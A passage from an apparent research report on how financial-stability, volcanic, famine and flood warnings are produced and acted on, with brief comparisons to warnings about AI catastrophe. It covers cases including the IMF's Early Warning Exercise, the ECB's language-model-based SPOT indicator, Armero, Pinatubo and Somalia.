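Constant warnings also make it hard for readers to tell an ordinary year from a dangerous one. A study for the European Systemic Risk Board finds that central banks overwhelmingly stress vulnerabilities in good times and bad, and that the tone of the ECB's report has stayed negative for two decades. When the ECB surveyed 86 readers in 2024, more than half thought it overstated some risks, and almost 40% thought it understated some. Neither group can show that it is right without probabilities for those risks.

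### The Bank of England's map, dashboard and scenarios

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has had a legal duty since 2013 to protect the stability of the financial system. The Bank's 2025 paper *Review of the analytical framework supporting financial policy*, by Bush, Hüser and colleagues, describes three modes of the committee's work: identifying, acting and monitoring. The committee first identifies ways the system could fail. If a problem could seriously threaten stability, the committee acts, either directly or by supporting another authority. If the problem is not serious enough, or somebody is already dealing with it, the committee monitors it.

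Bush and colleagues want to support this work with a map of how shocks spread. Staff would begin with the services people need (credit, insurance, savings and payments), then work backwards to look for weaknesses in the firms and markets behind each one. The map would record how badly a shock could hurt a firm and how far the damage could spread. An action that reduces one can increase the other. A fund that sells its bonds in a panic protects itself, but the sale lowers the value of those bonds for everyone else who holds them.

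A dashboard would attach indicators to the weaknesses and channels on the map. The Bank already follows many, including total credit relative to GDP, banks' capital and the share of new mortgages that are large relative to the value of the home. Researchers have linked many of these to the likelihood of a crisis or the depth of the recession that follows. Bush and colleagues also want a few broad measures of stress, such as ones based on asset prices, that do not always depend on knowing how a crisis would spread. If such a measure rose while the causal analysis showed no problem, staff would have reason to suspect that the analysis was incomplete.

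Central banks apply the map in scenarios. In the Bank of England's first system-wide exercise, around 50 banks, insurers, hedge funds, pension funds and other institutions worked through the same market shock. Breeden reports that banks often planned to cut lending by more than their customers expected. No institution could have learned this alone, because each knew only its own plans. An account of the shock that relied on hedge funds' expectations of their banks would have been wrong.

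Such exercises take a lot of work, so Bush and colleagues propose an easier version that staff could assemble from separate parts. One part might estimate how much money investors would pull out of funds after a shock. The next would use that figure to estimate the fall in bond prices, and another would estimate the effect on bank lending. Staff could also start from a given amount of damage and look for the conditions that would produce it. But errors can build up along the chain. If three estimates are each 20% too high, their product is 73% too high. Bush and colleagues accept that their method could also miss interactions between the parts, and they want to check it against other evidence.

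### The Early Warning Exercise

The IMF and the Financial Stability Board run a separate exercise for tail risks, called the Early Warning Exercise. G20 leaders asked for it in late 2008, in response to the financial crisis. The IMF's *Forewarned is forearmed* (2010) explains that analysts before the crisis had seen many of the weaknesses in different parts of the system but had failed to "connect the dots" or propose a response. The IMF's regular reports cover risks that are likely enough to affect policy now, while the exercise covers less likely ones. For each of these, staff try to show how officials could recognise that the risk was emerging and which policies they would then need to change.

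The Fund holds that a warning should be "precise and compelling" to get people to act, because naming a risk is not enough. Such a warning describes a serious but plausible scenario, explains what would happen if nobody acted, and gives specific advice.

Twice a year, officials from the IMF and the Financial Stability Board present the results to finance ministers and central bank governors. *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis* (Robinson, 2014), a paper for the Fund's own evaluation office, describes the meetings. Each member of the committee could bring two people, though about 80 were in the room. To encourage frank discussion, staff sent papers beforehand only to the lead speakers, and nobody took formal minutes. The IMF concentrated on the economy and its links with finance, and the Financial Stability Board on regulation.

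Because the meeting was secret, many senior officials who were not in the room never learned what their ministers had heard, so they could not follow it up. The meeting did not aim for agreement, and few national officials could name a policy that it had changed, although IMF staff believed that it had influenced some participants' thinking. The exercise could describe a danger, an indicator and a response, but it had no trigger because nobody committed to the response. *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise* argues that the two institutions had not made full use of working together, and Robinson found that their presentations were consistent but not integrated.

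The exercise left out the most extreme tail risks, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to copy it. IMF staff thought these risks were unlikely to produce a useful discussion, and they may well have been right about their audience. But if the exercise includes only stories that ministers find plausible, its warnings will miss any danger that sounds too strange, however much harm it would do. Human extinction from AI would probably have been excluded for this reason for most of the exercise's history. Robinson recommended finding another way to keep extreme risks in front of policymakers.

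### SPOT: measuring shocks with language models

Economists have good measures of many vulnerabilities, such as debt, but shocks can come from almost anywhere and are much harder to measure. In 2026, ECB researchers tried to fill the gap with an indicator called SPOT, for the severity and probability of triggers. "Trigger" here means a shock, not a threshold with an agreed response. Kellner, Lang and colleagues, in *A SPOT in the dark*, had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read two decades of *Financial Times* articles in three steps:

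1. From about 1.07 million articles, the model kept the 654,000 that were mainly about economics or finance.
2. From those, it picked out about 146,000 that pointed to an event that could severely damage the euro area's economy or financial system within a year.
3. It scored each of these for probability and severity, both from 0 to 3, and recorded when the harm was likely to come and what kind of event would cause it.

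SPOT is the average of probability times severity across all economic articles in a period. Articles that describe no possible shock score zero. If 20 of 100 articles describe a possible shock and each scores 2 for both probability and severity, SPOT is 20 × 4 / 100, or 0.8. Its average since 2005 is about 1.1, and its highest quarterly value is 2.2.

SPOT peaked around the start of the 2008 financial crisis, the euro area debt crisis in 2011, the pandemic in 2020 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Kellner and colleagues report that it rose ahead of these events. Unlike an index of market stress, it also showed what kind of shock journalists were worried about. In 2008 the articles were mostly about financial markets, and in 2022 the share about wars and other political conflicts jumped.

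SPOT probably gives short notice. The model predicted harm within one to three months for 58% of the articles it flagged, whereas euro area banks get a year's notice of some increases in their capital requirements. SPOT also relies on journalists, so it will miss any danger they overlook.

Kellner and colleagues then tested whether SPOT helps to estimate the worst plausible outcomes for growth, measured as the growth rate that an economy has only a 10% chance of falling below. Adding SPOT to a model that already included a measure of vulnerability improved the model's fit by more than 6% one quarter ahead and more than 10% one year ahead. Letting the effect of a shock depend on how vulnerable the economy was improved the fit by around two percentage points more. This supports the method's underlying idea that a shock does more damage when an economy is more vulnerable.

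Hindsight could make these results look better than they are. The model's training data ran to October 2023, so it may have learned which 2007 worries came true and scored those articles higher. The researchers told it to use only the information in each article, but a model may not be able to follow this instruction fully. The growth test used data from 2005 to early 2024, almost all from before the training data ended.

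To check for hindsight, the researchers compared the model with GPT-5-mini, whose training data ended later. If hindsight mattered, the two models should have agreed less often on articles published between their cut-offs, a period covered only by GPT-5-mini's training data. They agreed on 83.5% of articles from before the older model's cut-off, 82.5% of those between the two cut-offs and 82.9% of later ones. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the check covered only whether an article described a possible shock, not the scores for probability and severity. Hindsight could also have affected just the few months before each crisis, which would barely change an average over many years. Better evidence comes from spring 2026, long after the older model's training data ended, when SPOT rose sharply during the war in the Middle East. But the war had already begun, so this shows only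 that SPOT can detect alarm in the news.

SPOT's level also cannot be used as a probability in the cost-loss rule, because it depends on which model classifies the articles. On the same sample, GPT-4o-mini found a possible shock in 24% of articles, GPT-5-mini in 11% and the larger GPT-4o in 8%. Their results agreed much more closely on when the danger was rising or falling. An official could reasonably use SPOT to decide when to look more closely, but not how much to spend.

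### When a warning can cause the crisis

Unlike a storm forecast, a warning about a bank can cause the event it warns of. Depositors who hear that the bank is weak may withdraw their money, which forces it to sell assets at low prices and weakens it further. If a central bank instead says that the financial system is safe, investors may borrow more and take larger risks, which makes the system less safe. Fell and colleagues' 2024 article describes the problem as a choice between causing panic by overstating risks and playing down real vulnerabilities. A central bank that warns early may raise a false alarm and lose credibility, but if it waits, the crisis may come first.

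The simple cost-loss rule leaves out this harm. Suppose a public warning would lead banks to make repairs that cut the risk of a crisis from 4% to 2%. If the warning itself has more than about a 2% chance of setting off a crisis, it does more harm than good. A private warning would then be better, if the people who hear it can make the repairs. This is one argument for holding the Early Warning Exercise in private, although the Fund gives different reasons, which are to allow frank discussion and to avoid confusion with its main forecast.

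Central banks also take care with the tone of their stability reports. Fell and colleagues suggested in 2026 that AI could compare each draft with the analysts' agreed ranking of risks and flag passages that had become more alarming or more soothing when the analysis had not changed. This could stop vivid writing from making a risk seem greater than the analysts judged it to be, but it would not help if their ranking was wrong.

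A warning may be unwelcome even if it causes no panic. Officials presented early results of the exercise at a seminar during the IMF's 2009 meetings in Istanbul. Jean-Pierre Landau, then deputy governor of the Bank of France, said there that leaders would have to make an "explicit social choice". According to GlobalCapital's *Early warnings will focus politicians' minds, officials hope*, the choice was between acting too early, which could hurt growth, and letting a bubble grow too large. Leaders can use a better causal story to see what each option would lead to, but they must still decide how much growth to give up for safety.

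Warnings about AI carry a similar risk. Rival companies and governments that hear a model is dangerously powerful also learn that such a model is worth having, which could speed up the race that makes a catastrophe more likely. Unlike a bank run, this would happen over months or years, so there would be more time to correct the effect but less chance that anyone would trace it to the warning.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

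The closest parallel to an AI catastrophe in central banking is a technology failure, such as a cyberattack that stops payments. Bush and colleagues observe that no such failure has yet seriously damaged the wider economy, so there are no past cases to estimate the harm from. They warn against concluding that the risk is low. Central bank staff can still map which services depend on which systems and ask firms how they would respond to a failure. People who work on AI could do the same for power grids or hospitals. For example, a grid operator can find AI systems that have too much access and reduce that access without knowing which model will misuse it, or when.

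Central banks have much better data than people trying to warn about AI. Supervisors can require banks to report their exposures, and the Bank of England has records of individual trades in some markets. Much of the equivalent information about AI stays inside the companies that build it, as California's complaint about OpenAI's undisclosed incidents suggests.

Central banks can also check their causal stories against past crises, for example by looking at whether heavy borrowing came before deep recessions. The euro area alone provides little evidence, since the ECB counts only three crises there since 2004 as systemic (2008, 2011 and 2020), but economists can also draw on the experience of many other countries. No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can test at most the early steps of a causal story about one, such as whether a model can find a flaw in a bank's software.

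The difference in legal powers may matter even more. The Financial Policy Committee can order financial regulators to take certain measures and make recommendations to many other bodies. *Financial Stability Governance and Central Bank Communications* (2024), which covers 24 central banks, finds that warnings do more to limit a deterioration in financial conditions when the central bank belongs to a committee with stronger powers. By contrast, the US government's early reviews of new AI models are voluntary. Easterly's proposed council could identify and monitor dangers from AI, but even if its weekly assessment included better stories, it would depend on the White House to act.

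Central banks can also respond after prevention has failed. Breeden accepts that nobody can foresee every crisis, and that protecting the system against every shock in advance would be neither possible nor desirable. The Bank of England can therefore lend cash to pension funds and insurers if the government bond market breaks down. It is reasonable for the Bank to publish warnings that will sometimes miss the danger because it has a good chance of containing a crisis it failed to prevent. There may be no similar chance to limit the damage after an AI catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity.

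## Do financial stability warnings change what anyone does?

Central banks publish warnings hoping that banks, investors and governments will act before a crisis. Investors respond to stability reports, but mainly to reassuring ones. Governments and regulators have responded to some warnings with new rules and left others unanswered for years, sometimes because they lacked the legal power to act.

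### How investors react

*Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability* (Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2014) covers more than 1,000 stability reports and speeches by 37 central banks over 14 years. Optimistic reports raised share prices, possibly for a long time, but pessimistic reports had no such effect. An earlier draft, *Macroprudential policy and central bank communication* (Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2010), gives detailed figures for a slightly smaller sample of 357 reports and 720 speeches and interviews from 36 countries, between 1996 and September 2009.

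The researchers measured tone with software that counted words on fixed lists, scoring each text by the frequency of optimistic words minus the frequency of pessimistic ones. They scored the overview of each report and the first news agency story about each speech, because they wanted to capture what investors received. They labelled the top third of scores optimistic and the bottom third pessimistic. A report could therefore be labelled pessimistic without predicting a crisis, as long as it sounded gloomier than most others.

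The researchers then measured how the shares of each country's banks and other financial firms responded. Shares might have risen after a report only because they were rising everywhere, so the researchers estimated what would have happened without it. Their model predicted each day's return from global financial shares, the day of the week, and the recent trend, volatility and level of the national index. They fitted it using only days at least 60 trading days away from any report or speech. The excess return is the actual return minus the predicted one. If the model predicted a 1% rise over five weeks and shares rose by 3%, the excess return was 2%.

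Prices moved an average of 0.32% in the direction of the report's tone on the day of publication, and the movement grew to about 2% over the next five to ten weeks. Around 60% of reports moved prices in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the effect came from optimistic reports, after which the excess return reached 2.9% within 45 trading days. After about 60% of pessimistic reports, prices were lower than predicted, but only slightly. Martin, Nagy Mohácsi and colleagues report in *Central bank communication on financial stability* that a 2011 version of the study put the average movement lower, at more than 1% in the following month.

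Speeches influenced prices during the crisis of 2007–10 but had smaller effects in calm times. In the 2010 draft, stability reports had no systematic effect during the crisis. One reason may be that reports come out on fixed dates, so their publication is not news, whereas a governor who chooses to talk about financial stability reveals some concern. The speeches also made prices more volatile. A speech on its own moved prices in the direction of its tone, but one given within 60 days of another was less effective and raised volatility more. This fits the worry that constant warnings lose their effect. Another possible explanation is that governors speak most often when investors are too frightened to listen.

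### What share prices cannot show

Investors may have ignored pessimistic reports because they already knew the bad news. Born and colleagues found that share prices were considerably more volatile in the weeks before pessimistic reports than before other reports. Central banks that fear causing a panic may also tone down their worst news, leaving investors with little to react to.

Even a large market reaction would not show that anyone had made the financial system safer. Suppose a report persuades a government to make banks hold more capital. Bank shares might fall because investors expect lower profits, or rise because the banks are less likely to fail. Investors might also respond to a report by selling bank shares, which would lower prices while the banks go on making the same risky loans. Born and colleagues count a report as effective if market prices come to reflect the view it expresses.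 That definition is reasonable for a study of markets, but a warning can meet it without preventing anything.

The effect of optimistic reports is also worrying. Reports around the world became steadily more optimistic after 2000, peaking in early 2006, about a year and a half before the crisis began. If a reassuring report raises bank shares by 2% or 3%, central banks were helping to push those shares up while the system was becoming more fragile. Born and colleagues view the same figures more favourably, because they think the turn in 2006 shows that the reports' writers partly anticipated the crisis.

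The study also cannot show whether causal narratives make a difference, because the software only counts words. A report that explains how a fall in house prices would affect the banks could get the same score as a list of negative adjectives. The software also scored reports for language about action and change. Share prices tended to fall after reports with a lot of it, though markets also became calmer. But a report can use such language without telling anyone what to do.

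### Tone and later crises

In *Sentiment in Central Banks' Financial Stability Reports*, Correa, Garud and colleagues (2021) tracked the tone of these reports in 30 countries from 2005 to 2017. They made a list of positive and negative words specifically for stability reports, because a general word list can misjudge a specialised text. They found that the tone depended mostly on the condition of the banking sector.

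According to Martin and colleagues' summary, when the index of gloom rose by one percentage point, the probability of a banking crisis rose by 29 percentage points. This result came mainly from the crisis of 2008, so it is weak evidence of how well tone would predict a different kind of crisis. Central banks also tended to cut interest rates after the tone of their reports worsened. The reports may not have caused the cuts, because the same institution wrote the report and set the interest rate, and it probably based both on the same information.

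Tone can also depend on what other tools a central bank has. Londono, Correa and Claessens found that central banks on the committees with real powers that make warnings more effective also use a calmer tone after financial conditions worsen. They suggest that a central bank with other tools has less reason to "cry wolf". If so, some of the gloomiest reports may come from central banks with few other tools, and a reader who compared two countries by tone could misjudge which was in more danger.

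By contrast, Born and colleagues found no major difference in how investors reacted to central banks that supervised banks and those that did not. The two results do not conflict, because supervision and committee membership are different powers. But the results are a reason not to use market reactions to measure how much good a warning does.

### From reports to rules in Central Europe

Martin and colleagues compared reports directly with policy decisions. They used a large language model to sort the sentences in report summaries from the European Central Bank (ECB) and eight national central banks by topic, and to judge whether each sentence signalled rising or falling danger. They then compared the national results with countercyclical capital buffers and limits on household borrowing. The buffers are extra capital that banks must build up in good times and that regulators can release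 in bad times. The borrowing limits include caps on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the home.

Czechia and Slovakia used the capital buffer actively, and broadly in line with the level of concern about household debt and housing in their reports. Romania, Hungary, Slovenia and Croatia kept their buffers at zero for most of the period, so they had nothing to release when the pandemic began. They introduced buffers later, perhaps to prepare for the next shock, often while the tone of their reports was improving. Austria and Poland did not use the buffer actively.

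Limits on household borrowing were more common, and only Croatia had none before 2025. The link with the reports was again clearest in Czechia and Slovakia. Hungary adopted limits in 2013, after heavy losses, and then barely changed them while the tone of its reports varied widely. Austria tightened its limits before its reports became much gloomier in 2023. Officials there seem to have acted on their analysis before expressing their concern in public.

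There were too few decisions for a statistical test, so the researchers compared the charts by eye. A close match would not prove that the published warning caused the decision, since the same staff may have contributed to both. A warning could also work despite a poor match, because the regulator may not need a rule if banks respond to the report by lending more carefully.

The ECB did not act quickly on its own warnings about inflation, although nobody doubted its power to act. Its stability report began to mention the risks from inflation in autumn 2021, and mentioned them far more often in spring 2022. The ECB did not raise interest rates until July 2022. Its monetary policy statements had begun to discuss inflation before then, but bond purchases and earlier guidance about future policy kept the overall message relaxed. The officials who set rates may have had good reasons to wait.

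### Warnings before 2008

The Bank of England noticed many of the weaknesses that led to losses in 2008, as Breeden has acknowledged. Its stability report of April 2007 pointed to the low returns investors accepted for taking risks, high household debt, and banks' growing reliance on borrowing from financial markets. But the report also called the British financial system highly resilient, though more vulnerable than before to a sudden change in conditions. A bank's directors could have read it as a reason either to cut back or to carry on. Five months later, savers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended on market borrowing and could no longer get it.

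The Bank of England could do little more than publish its concerns, because the government had moved the supervision of individual banks to a separate regulator, the Financial Services Authority, in the late 1990s. In a speech in June 2009, Mervyn King, then the Bank's governor, compared the Bank to a church whose congregation attended weddings and burials but ignored the sermons in between. He thought warnings were unlikely to work on people who were making large profits from the behaviour they were being warned about.

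Hungary's central bank warned of a more specific danger. From 2004 its reports expressed concern about the rapid growth of household debt, much of it in foreign currencies. Most of these borrowers earned forints and had no protection against a fall in the exchange rate. If the forint lost a fifth of its value, their monthly payments would rise by 25%. Many households could then default, and the banks would lose money. But neither the central bank nor the separate supervisor had the legal tools to restrict such loans. They issued a recommendation in early 2008, and Hungary needed a rescue programme from the IMF and the EU during the crisis.

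Croatia faced a similar danger. Before the crisis, its central bank used rules on banks' capital and liquid assets to discourage lending in foreign currencies, though its reports expressed concern about such loans only sometimes. Croatia warned the public less consistently than the other country but took stronger action because it had more power to do so.

Austria's central bank was much less worried, although Austrian banks owned many of the largest banks in the region. Its reports were strongly positive for most of the period before the crisis, partly because it was confident in its banks' strength. During the crisis, its reports became the most negative in the group. Poland's central bank had also been fairly positive, but Poland was the only country in the region to avoid a recession. Optimistic reports were sometimes right, which made it harder to know in advance which ones to believe.

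### Why so little followed

One possible reason is that nobody told a convincing story. By the IMF's own account, analysts saw separate weaknesses but failed to connect them. Robinson cites an internal review in 2008, which found that only about 36% of the IMF's reports on individual countries discussed the main risks satisfactorily. Common failings were long lists with no priorities, too much hedging, and a focus on the most obvious risks. A finance minister who read such a list would not have known what to fix first. But the lack of a convincing story cannot be the whole reason, because the danger in Hungary was easy to explain and the authorities still only issued a recommendation.

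In other cases, officials believed a rival story in which the system was safe. Austria's central bank believed that the country's banks were strong. According to Robinson, the IMF implicitly assumed that crises in rich countries were very unlikely, so it did little to look for weaknesses there. Martin and colleagues suggest that authorities across Central Europe had too much faith in agreements between the supervisors of parent banks and those of their foreign subsidiaries, which proved useless in the crisis. The evidence for this explanation is fairly good, because some of these officials wrote at the time that they were confident. The explanation also suggests that a warning needs to include the reasons the reassuring story is wrong, because readers who are only given the two side by side can choose the one they prefer.

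A lack of power best explains Hungary's weak response, since its authorities could not have restricted the loans however worried they were. It explains less about Britain, where the Bank of England could see the danger to the whole system but did not supervise the banks creating it, while the Financial Services Authority could have put pressure on individual banks. Authorities also do not always use the power they have. Several countries in Central Europe left their capital buffers at zero for years after they gained the power to raise them, and the ECB could have raised interest rates earlier than it did.

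Finally, officials may have understood the danger and decided that prevention cost too much. Restricting lending during a boom imposes a cost at once, while the benefit comes years later and may go unnoticed. Landau described this in Istanbul as an "explicit social choice" between growth and safety. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, has also argued that people see the least risk during booms, which is when risks usually build up.

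Reluctance of this kind is hard to prove, because a government that doesn't want to restrict mortgages will rarely say that it fears the voters. It is more likely to say that it doubts the danger, and may come to believe this. Outsiders therefore can't easily distinguish a government that is unwilling to anger voters from one that believes a rival account of the risk. Hungary's limits on household borrowing in 2013 fit either explanation, because by then losses had made the danger obvious and there was no longer a boom to spoil.

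These explanations call for different remedies. A better causal narrative could help officials who have not understood the danger, and perhaps those who believe a rival narrative. It would not have given Hungary's central bank the power to restrict loans. If officials understand the danger but do not want to face the political consequences of acting, a narrative might help if it also persuaded voters. Martin and colleagues report a suggestion to describe financial rules to households in familiar terms, such as protecting their savings or taking out insurance.

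### The IMF's warnings after the crisis

After 2008 the IMF greatly expanded its work on risks. By 2014, when Robinson evaluated this work, five departments were running nine major exercises, including three regular publications on the world economy, financial stability and government finances, as well as the confidential Early Warning Exercise. Officials and IMF staff agreed that the analysis had improved a great deal, but found the volume of material very hard to absorb. The publications were also sometimes inconsistent with one another on important points.

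Many national officials told Robinson that the IMF's models were a "black box", which made them less willing to act on the results. The IMF's ratings of countries' vulnerability show how this could happen. Models produced one rating for each country, and the IMF's specialists on that country then produced the final one. In summer 2013 the two agreed for about two-thirds of 145 countries. The specialists' rating was higher in half of the remaining cases and lower in the other half. A government that learned only its final rating would not know whether the rating came from the data or from judgement, or how to improve it.

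The Early Warning Exercise's warnings were meant to be clear, but few people heard them. Ministers and central bank governors were very keen to attend, but most valued hearing their colleagues' views more than the warnings. Some became defensive when the discussion turned to risks. Some attended on behalf of several countries but did not always report back to the others. The IMF also briefed its executive board about a week before each meeting, but senior officials in one major country did not know about this briefing.

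Robinson found only two specific examples of follow-up in national governments. One central bank governor asked staff to study what a risk discussed at the meeting would mean for their country, and a finance minister used an idea from the exercise in a speech. The IMF and the Financial Stability Board kept an agreed list of the main risks until 2012, when they dropped it. The list took a lot of work and often had little connection with what they finally presented.

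Robinson recommended that the IMF prepare a short summary of all its risk work for each ministerial meeting and describe its models plainly, including their weaknesses. A separate critique of the Early Warning Exercise called for more effort to get national policymakers to act on the exercise's findings. Both proposals would make the warnings easier to use without obliging anyone to respond.

The evaluation came early, when the oldest of the new exercises was only about five years old. Those were also crisis years, when officials had strong reasons to think about danger. Robinson expected officials to be less receptive in quieter times, so the long-run effect of the warnings may be even smaller than these interviews suggest.

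### How much the stories helped

The Early Warning Exercise was the most deliberate attempt to use causal narratives. Its results suggest that a good narrative is not enough to make governments act, even when finance ministers hear it in person. But secrecy kept the narratives from most of the officials who would have had to act on them, so the test was not a fair one. The exercise also left out the strangest dangers, so we can't tell from it whether a narrative could make ministers take such a danger seriously.

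Causal accounts seem to have been more useful for choosing a measure. Croatia's central bank knew that loans in foreign currencies could cause bank losses if the exchange rate fell, so it could aim its rules at those loans. Hungary's authorities understood the same problem. Their 2008 recommendation addressed the right loans, but it came too late and was not binding.

None of these cases can show whether a story persuades officials who would have ignored a number. Central banks rarely publish a probability of a crisis, so we can't compare their warnings with similar ones that gave only a number.

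## Why were some disaster, famine and security warnings heeded and others ignored?

Financial crises differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one warning worked and another failed. Natural disasters are easier to compare, because people have sometimes responded very differently to similar dangers. Two droughts in Somalia and two volcanoes are among the clearest examples.

### Nevado del Ruiz and Pinatubo

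On the night of 13 November 1985, the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted and melted part of its ice cap. The meltwater rushed down the river valleys, picking up soil and rock and forming fast volcanic mudflows called lahars. About two hours later, one of them buried the town of Armero and killed an estimated 22,000 people there.

Scientists had warned of almost exactly the disaster that struck Armero, Colombia. The Ruiz volcano had been restless for eleven months, and *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, part of a US National Research Council study of the disaster, describes the warnings. Colombia's geological institute pointed out that earthquakes like those at Ruiz had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time worldwide. In October it published a map showing mud covering all of Armero, and put the chance of catastrophic lahars (volcanic mudflows) at 100% if the volcano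 erupted. Together, the two figures imply roughly a one in four chance of disaster, but not when it would happen.

The missing date made the decision hard, because keeping a town empty for months would be very expensive. If the 25% had been spread evenly over 100 days, the risk each night would have been 0.25%, or 55 expected deaths. The risk was higher on the night of the eruption, because ash had been falling on Armero since late afternoon. Many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour.

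The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) reconstructs that evening. A regional emergency committee met at 5 p.m., and at about 7.30 the Red Cross reportedly told its Armero office to evacuate the town, but nobody organised an evacuation. A priest and radio announcers had urged residents to stay calm. A storm cut the electricity and may have drowned out the noise of the volcano. After the main eruption, shortly after 9 p.m., local officials may have had up to an hour and three-quarters to raise the alarm. Some of them expected only ash, or a flood like a recent one that had done little damage. The mayor reportedly expected the mud to move slowly enough to leave plenty of time to act, and when it arrived was telling someone over amateur radio that there was not much danger.

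The people of Armero therefore had a map, a probability and a causal account of the danger, but some of the officials who mattered most misunderstood how the harm would reach the town. This is strong evidence that such a misunderstanding can make a warning fail, but it is not the only explanation. *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (Voight, 1990) argues that the government was unwilling to bear the cost of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Members of Congress had also criticised the scientists and civil defence officials for frightening the public. The town's emergency plan was unfinished, and a meeting to improve it was scheduled for two days after the eruption.

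Six years later, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines produced one of the largest eruptions of the century. It had been quiet for about 500 years, and many local people didn't know it was a volcano. Yet more than 60,000 people left before the worst of the eruption, and more than 20,000 of them would otherwise have died, according to *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings* by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, who gave the warnings. They count 200 to 300 deaths from the eruption itself, while Newhall (2021), in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't*, puts the number at about 400.

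The scientists had about ten weeks, from the first steam explosions on 2 April to the main eruption on 15 June. During May they told officials that they didn't know whether Pinatubo would erupt, but that any eruption would almost certainly be big. This was much like the warning at Ruiz. They also introduced a scale of five alert levels. Level 3 meant "eruption possible within 2 weeks" and level 4 "eruption possible within 24 hours". Many people took level 3 to mean the volcano would erupt in exactly two weeks.

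On 17 May the scientists showed civil defence officials and US air force commanders a probability tree of the steps to a disaster: whether magma was rising, whether it would erupt, how large the eruption would be, and how far and in which direction hot ash would flow. Each step had a probability, and multiplying them gave the probability of each outcome. The tree combined a causal narrative with numbers, and the officials seemed to understand it. But Punongbayan and colleagues thought it too technical for most people, and don't know whether it affected anyone's decisions.

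The scientists relied more on a film by Maurice Krafft, a French volcanologist. He had made it in response to the deaths at Armero, to show how fast mudflows and hot ash travel and what they do to people and houses. The scientists showed parts of it to President Corazon Aquino, the defence secretary, governors, military commanders, students and villagers, and handed out about 50 copies. A shot of a girl trapped in the mud at Armero made audiences gasp. The first response was usually shock, disbelief or denial, but the film gradually won over some sceptics.

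About 25,000 residents and 14,500 Americans from Clark Air Base had left by 10 June, two days before the first large explosions. They made up more than 60% of those who had left by 14 June, which gives some idea of how much the warnings achieved before people could see a large eruption for themselves. However, a survey by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, in *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, found that 29% of the 234 people questioned learned of the danger only when they saw those explosions.

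Pinatubo had several advantages over Ruiz besides the film. Its activity increased over about ten days, and the explosions of 12 June took place in clear weather. The final stage at Ruiz lasted two hours, at night and in a storm. Newhall thinks that more people would have died if Pinatubo had gone straight to its largest eruption. The Philippine and American scientists already trusted each other, and the US military lent them helicopters. Raymundo Punongbayan, who led the Philippine volcano institute, was also willing to risk a false alarm. He declared the highest alert level on 9 June, when some colleagues thought it was too early, and could have lost his job if nothing had happened.

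The warnings at Pinatubo also understated the danger from ash, which the scientists treated as more of a nuisance than a deadly danger. Most of the deaths occurred when roofs collapsed under ash that a typhoon had soaked and made much heavier. Evacuation also led to deaths. Newhall's *The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo and its muddy aftermath* estimates that about 500 people died of measles in an evacuation camp.

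### Two droughts in Somalia

A famine develops over months, so there is more time to respond than in a volcanic eruption, which can kill a town in minutes. In Somalia, analysts issued warnings for eleven months before the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011. ENN, a network of nutrition specialists, quotes an alert from 15 March that predicted "localised famine conditions" in the south, with many more child deaths, "if the worst case scenario assumptions are realised". The main assumption was that the rains due from March to May would be poor. The alert described how the harm would come about, but the quoted passage gave no probability.

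Aid increased substantially only after the declaration, and about 258,000 people died. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, note that some researchers partly blame donors' difficulty with uncertain forecasts, but they put more weight on politics. The armed Islamist group al Shabaab controlled much of the affected area. The World Food Programme had withdrawn in 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking food aid, and al Shabaab then banned it from returning. Aid workers feared prosecution under US anti-terrorism laws for working there. Funding for the region fell by half between 2008 and 2011, and agencies held off asking for more because they thought donors would refuse.

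A better story would have solved few of these problems. It might have made donors more willing to pay or to change their rules, but it would not have persuaded al Shabaab to let the World Food Programme in. Many of the warnings had come from FEWS NET, a US-funded network. Its *When early warning is not enough* (2012) argues that preventable food emergencies will continue, however good the warnings are, unless people have incentives to act early.

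The rains failed again in late 2016, and the warning had much the same form as in 2011. *Somalia Post Deyr 2016/17 Seasonal Assessment Key Findings* said that famine would be expected in a worst case with three conditions: very poor rains from April to June 2017, purchasing power falling to its 2010–11 level, and aid failing to reach the people who needed it. Donors could see from the third condition what they could do to prevent the famine. The warning again gave no probability for the worst case.

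Donors and agencies acted sooner in Somalia's 2017–18 crisis than in the crisis of 2010–12. *How to Free Children Like Samira from Somalia's Cycle of Drought, Conflict & Hunger* (Watkins, 2017) reports that $667 million of aid had arrived by September 2017. No famine followed, but LSHTM's *Crisis-induced deaths in Somalia* estimates that the later crisis killed about 45,000 people, compared with 256,000 in 2010–12.

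Clayton, Ibrahim and Yusuf (2019), in *The 2017 pre-famine response in Somalia*, attribute the better response partly to the memory of the 2011 famine and partly to funding that agencies could redirect as conditions changed, but they judge that large-scale work should have begun in 2016. According to a review for DFID, then the British aid ministry, nobody can show that aid prevented a famine in 2017, because the drought might not have caused one even without aid, or Somalis' own efforts might have been enough to prevent it.

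The comparison counts against a simple version of the narrative explanation. Both warnings described a worst case and the conditions that would lead to it, yet donors responded much faster to the second. The two cases differed more obviously in memory, money and politics. But the memory of 2011 may itself have worked as a story, since people who had seen one famine could picture another without an analyst describing it.

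### The floods of July 2021

In July 2021, floods in Germany, Belgium and neighbouring countries killed more than 200 people. The European Flood Awareness System sent its first notices about the Rhine basin on 10 July, four days before the worst night. The system runs many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and uses the share that end in a flood to estimate the probability of one. These forecasts were more useful for large rivers than for small valleys such as the Ahr valley in western Germany, where more than 130 people died.

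Official procedures often required near certainty before officials could take the strongest measures, but probabilistic forecasts rarely reach that level until a flood is close. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a severe flood at 30% three days ahead and 90% three hours ahead. Under the cost-loss rule, 30% would easily justify moving ambulances or evacuating a care home near the river. An official who must wait for 90% has only three hours to act, perhaps at night and with the roads already flooded.

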